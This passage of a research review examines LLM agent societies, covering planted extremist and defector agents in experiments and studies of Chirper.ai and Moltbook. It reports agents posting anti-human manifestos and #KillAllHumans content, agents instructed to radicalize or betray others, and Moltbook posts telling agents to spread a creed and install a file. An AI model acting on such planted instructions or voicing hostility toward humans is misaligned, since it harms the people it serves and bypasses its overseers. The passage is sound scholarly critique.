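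Some of the changes are hard to explain by the scenario alone. In an epidemic scenario, willingness to be vaccinated fell by about 3 points from a starting average of 5.3, although an outbreak should, if anything, make vaccination more attractive. In the election, GPT-5.5 agents became keener to vote but less willing to support electoral reform, an unusual combination that matched the extremists' instructions. The extremists' messages probably mattered in these cases, and the scenario may have mattered more in the financial crisis. Running each scenario with no extremists, and again with five equally persistent moderates, would separate the effects of the messages from those of the scenario.

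Giving the extremists well-connected positions barely changed the shift under the default method of spreading messages (3.15 points, against 3.16 for random positions). It raised the shift, to 3.66 points, only when agents could stop passing the narrative on. This fits the idea that the number and position of extremists matter little once the program delivers their message to everyone.

### Persistent defectors do damage beyond their own games

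One part of EXAM does have a proper comparison group. Agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each neighbor, with and without five agents instructed to defect (betray their partner) almost regardless of what the partner did. The defectors lowered the overall cooperation rate from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7.

Some of this fall comes directly from the five agents' own choices, and some from other agents sensibly retaliating against them. Five agents with about six neighbors each take part in roughly 30 of the 312 games in a round. If neither player ever cooperated in those games and nothing else changed, the cooperation rate would fall by about 9 points with GPT-5.5 and 7.5 with GLM-4.7. The actual falls were 12.4 and 12.5 points, so some ordinary agents probably also became less cooperative with each other.

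The agents' private notes suggest how this might happen. After a neighbor had repeatedly betrayed them, several wrote that cooperation in general felt unsafe. An agent that applies this lesson to other games punishes neighbors who have done nothing wrong. This change in behavior lowers the group's score, so it is more persuasive evidence than a higher rating on a questionnaire, but it looks more like caution than devotion to a cause.

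### Extremists by instruction

The influencers studied by Seckin and colleagues and the extremists in EXAM held their positions because their prompts told them to. Chen and colleagues list resistance to change as a defining feature of an extremist, but they built it into the agents rather than observing it emerge, so no ordinary agent could change an extremist's position, however good its arguments. Some networks of agents have split into camps without planted extremists, but these two experiments don't show that interaction can produce agents that won't change their positions.

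A simple extension could test whether influence creates new extremists. After the target's 30-turn conversation, the experimenter would remove the influencer and pair the target with a fresh agent, with no instruction to persuade anyone. If the target argued for its new position unprompted, held it against good objections and made the fresh agent more extreme, radicalization could spread without further instructions. If the target's answers drifted back, as the Claude agents' answers did in the election scenario, the extremism would depend on the influencer that was instructed to promote it.

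## What happens on platforms where agents meet freely?

On public platforms, agents tend to connect with others that write about similar things, but researchers have found little sign of lasting factions or widely shared belief systems. The evidence comes mainly from Chirper.ai, which opened in 2023, and Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. Far more agents interact on these platforms than in most experiments, but nobody controls what each agent reads, and on Moltbook people can write posts themselves or prompt agents to write them.

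### Who follows whom on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai resembles X. A person writes a short description of an agent, called a backstory, and the platform runs the agent without further help. At each step the agent chooses an action, such as posting, replying, searching or following another agent, and it has a memory of its past actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents over about a year.

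Similarity was measured with a program that turns each post into 384 numbers, with related posts getting similar numbers. Agents in the same community of followers were 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities. The accounts that agents followed were on average 1.91 times as similar to them as the accounts they didn't follow. This suggests that agents preferred similar accounts from the start, but the published formula doesn't include the posts' dates, so it may count posts that agents wrote after they had connected.

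*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, an earlier study by James He, Steve Rathje and colleagues (*British Journal of Psychology*, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It found that communities among 33,299 Chirper agents formed around a common language and, among the English-speaking agents, around similar content. Hashemi and Macy object that the study covered only 24 days and relied on likes, dislikes and comments, which bias the results toward similarity. An agent that searches for posts about cats will mostly react to agents that write about cats, even if it has no preference for them. But following has the same problem, because an agent can only follow accounts it has come across.

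### Toxic language and hostility toward humans

Hashemi and Macy scored posts with Perspective, Google's tool for detecting abusive language, and found that 31% of agents had written at least one toxic post. These agents were only slightly more connected to one another than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means random ties and 1 means complete separation, the figure was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two networks of people on Twitter.

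Humans were the seventh most popular topic, and posts about them contained more anger and disgust than average but also more optimism. Only 91 agents, about 0.3% of the total, used the hashtag #KillAllHumans, and some of their posts were about a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration". The hashtag began with an agent that had nine followers. #AIRights, which began with a much better-connected agent, reached 1,833 agents.

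Hashemi and Macy also had GPT-4o mini label each post about humans as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and averaged the labels for each agent. The averages clustered near −1 and +1, which they describe as polarization, in the sense of opinion splitting into two camps. However, an agent that mentioned humans only once can only have an average of −1, 0 or +1, and they report no minimum number of posts. Each average also covers the whole year, so the averages can't show whether the two camps moved apart.

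### Left and right

Hashemi and Macy selected posts containing any of 253 political terms. They had GPT-4o mini classify each post three times, once each in the role of a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, and used the majority label. Among agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, 1,678 were liberal and 310 were conservative. The imbalance is consistent with the liberal leaning of many models, although the agents' backstories may also have contributed. Conservative posts were more toxic on average.

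| Measure | Chirper.ai | Networks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Ties between the two sides, relative to chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Ties within a side, relative to chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| One-sidedness of a user's connections | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Assortativity (0 = random ties, 1 = complete separation) | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Hashemi and Macy conclude from the third row that the agents were more polarized than people. Most of that difference probably arises because most of the agents were liberal. If the measure runs from 0 (evenly balanced) to 1 (all on one side), an agent that chose its connections at random from a population that is 84% liberal would score about 2 × (0.84 − 0.5) = 0.68. Assortativity, which allows for unequal numbers of ties, suggests that the agents sorted themselves by politics much less than people do.

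The study measured how agents were connected but did not track their political leanings over time. It therefore does not show whether liberal agents became more liberal after talking to one another, as group polarization would require.

### Moltbook: many comments, little conversation

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Each agent has a file describing its personality. At regular intervals, the program fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server, and the agent works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

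Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from one platform's first 40 days for *Form Without Function*. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and that 64.6% of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered. Their classifier detected conflict in only 0.01% of cases. Agents that argue so rarely would find it hard to form rival factions.

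*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports the most careful test of convergence. The average content of a day's posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained very different from one another, so the platform did not become one large echo chamber. Li and colleagues also compared what agents posted before and after commenting on another agent's post. The agents' later posts were no closer to that post than their earlier ones had been, and they were no closer to randomly chosen posts from the same day. Upvotes had no detectable effect on what agents posted.

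These comparisons are a strength, but the method captures topics better than opinions. If an agent switched from defending AI rights to attacking them, its posts would still be about AI rights, so the method might show almost no change.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about upvotes, suggesting that social rewards pull agents away from their personas. Of the 9,214 agents they examined, 71% wrote posts that matched their stated personas less closely after their most popular post than before it. But agents were drifting from their personas during their first week anyway, and the study had no comparison group without a reward. Also, more than half of all posts in the data were standardized commands for creating a digital token, most of them from a single day in February. An agent that started posting these commands after its most popular post would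 seem to have drifted, unless the analysis excluded them.

Feng and colleagues also report that conflict is contagious. Hostile comments made up 13.7% of replies to hostile posts, compared with 3.6% of replies to other posts. Agents might be picking up hostility from one another, but each could also be reacting separately to the same insult.

### A lobster religion

Within days of Moltbook's opening, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, in which shedding a shell stands for change. It had sacred texts and a website, and it drew worldwide press coverage. But *Agents in the Wild* (2026), which studied 27,269 agents, counted only 51 subscribers and 153 posts in the religion's Moltbook community.

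The creed also seems to have depended on very few authors. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that one agent wrote most of the posts about it. Some posts included instructions to carry the message to other platforms and install a file, which might have let the creed spread by itself, but the paper found fewer than ten posts with the installation instruction from other agents. It concludes that probably no self-spreading idea succeeded on Moltbook, despite several attempts.

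Reports of hostility toward humans vary with the period and method. An early analysis of 19,802 posts, cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues, described anti-human sentiment as widespread. A larger keyword search in Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found anti-human manifestos in 0.43% of posts before a security breach took the platform offline and in 0.06% afterward.

### How much did people write?

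Nobody knows exactly what happens on these platforms, partly because it is hard to tell which posts humans directed. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media reported that a flaw let people post as any agent. Ning Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent following its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting it will probably interrupt the rhythm. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give 1.16.

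Ning Li classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral themes examined began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about Crustafarianism, machine consciousness and cryptocurrency all came from irregular accounts. The account that posted the first anti-human manifesto fell in the unclear range, so the case for human involvement there depends on the drop after the outage.

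The method probably overestimates human involvement. Agents check the site on a schedule but don't have to post each time. An agent that posted after a random one in five checks would score about 0.9 without any human help. The outage can also raise scores. An agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.4, which would count as human-influenced unless the calculation excludes the outage.

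Ning Li treats the outage as the main validation because agents needed their owners to reconnect them, but the paper says in one place that human-influenced agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did. The dates it gives also imply an outage of nearly 68 hours, not 44. The drop in anti-human posts could partly reflect fading novelty. People probably prompted much of the most striking content, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

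People can also shape what an agent posts without prompting each message. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the person who configures an agent determines what it believes and which topics it discusses. The platform's instructions matter too. Moltbook's instructions had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, so the phrase "my human", which appeared in 17.2% of posts before the outage, may not be a custom that arose among the agents.

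### Influence or similarity?

Connected agents can resemble each other because one influenced the other, or because similar agents found each other. A record of posts and follows can't fully separate these two causes, even if it shows whether the resemblance or the connection came first.

Suppose half of all agents have a line in their configuration that gives them a 20% chance each month of taking up a certain cause, and the others never take it up. Each agent follows one other, which has the same configuration 80% of the time, and no agent influences another. Among agents that have not taken up the cause after a month, those following an agent that has done so have a 15% chance of taking it up the next month, while the rest have an 8% chance. The cause seems to spread from agent to agent, although each agent acts only on its own configuration.

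Hashemi and Macy's main evidence of influence is that connected agents, including those with no backstory, became about six times as similar over a year. But there is no published comparison with unconnected pairs, and all agents may have been converging in style, since their posts became easier for a detector to recognize as AI-generated. Agents also drifted away from their backstories, which Hashemi and Macy attribute to interaction. The platform may also have contributed, because *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) describes it as gradually refining each account's characteristics.

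Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, went further toward separating the two explanations. They scored how masculine or feminine each Chirper agent's language was every week, from 0 to 100. To measure the choice of similar partners, they examined which new ties formed. To measure influence, they estimated

ΔXᵢₜ = φXᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γX̄ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + αᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ

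where ΔXᵢₜ is the change in agent i's score in week t, Xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is its score the week before, and X̄ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the average score of the agents it followed that week. The term αᵢ removes lasting differences between agents, τₜ removes changes that affected everyone in the same week, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. A positive γ means that agents moved toward those they followed.

In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score between two agents lowered the odds of a new tie by 17.5%. Clear influence appeared only in weeks 33 to 48. Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar partners and later adapted to them. This is better evidence than rising similarity alone, but the platform changed its underlying models around July 2023, roughly when agents stopped favoring similar partners, and the new models may explain that shift. The equation also can't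 remove the effect of a change that reached only some connected agents, such as a popular thread they had all read.

To settle the question, a platform would have to log much more than posts and follows:

- every message placed in an agent's context, including those it did not answer
- the rest of the context, with each version of the personality file, which some agents can rewrite themselves according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026)
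- the model, its version and its settings
- whether a schedule or a person triggered each action
- every unfollow and deletion, since ties that last may be the ones between agents that stayed similar

With such a log, researchers could remove one peer's message from an agent's context, rerun the same model many times and see how its reply changed, which is impossible with people. Measuring effects that build up over weeks would also require the platform to randomly vary what agents see. Researchers have done this on a site for people, where one randomly added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

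### A reminder to consider others

Hashemi and Macy tested a simple way to reduce toxic posting, which they call Chain of Social Thought. They took 500 Chirper agents that had written toxic posts and asked each whether it would share the same post again. Half of them first read an instruction to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions. The agents that read this instruction were 43% less willing to share the post.

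The agents only stated what they would do, and the reminder strongly hints at the desired answer. It may also make agents reluctant to share anything, which a test with harmless posts could check. The experiment didn't measure whether the reminder changes political views or reduces splitting.

Whether such a reminder works could depend on where the platform puts it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist they followed on every visit.
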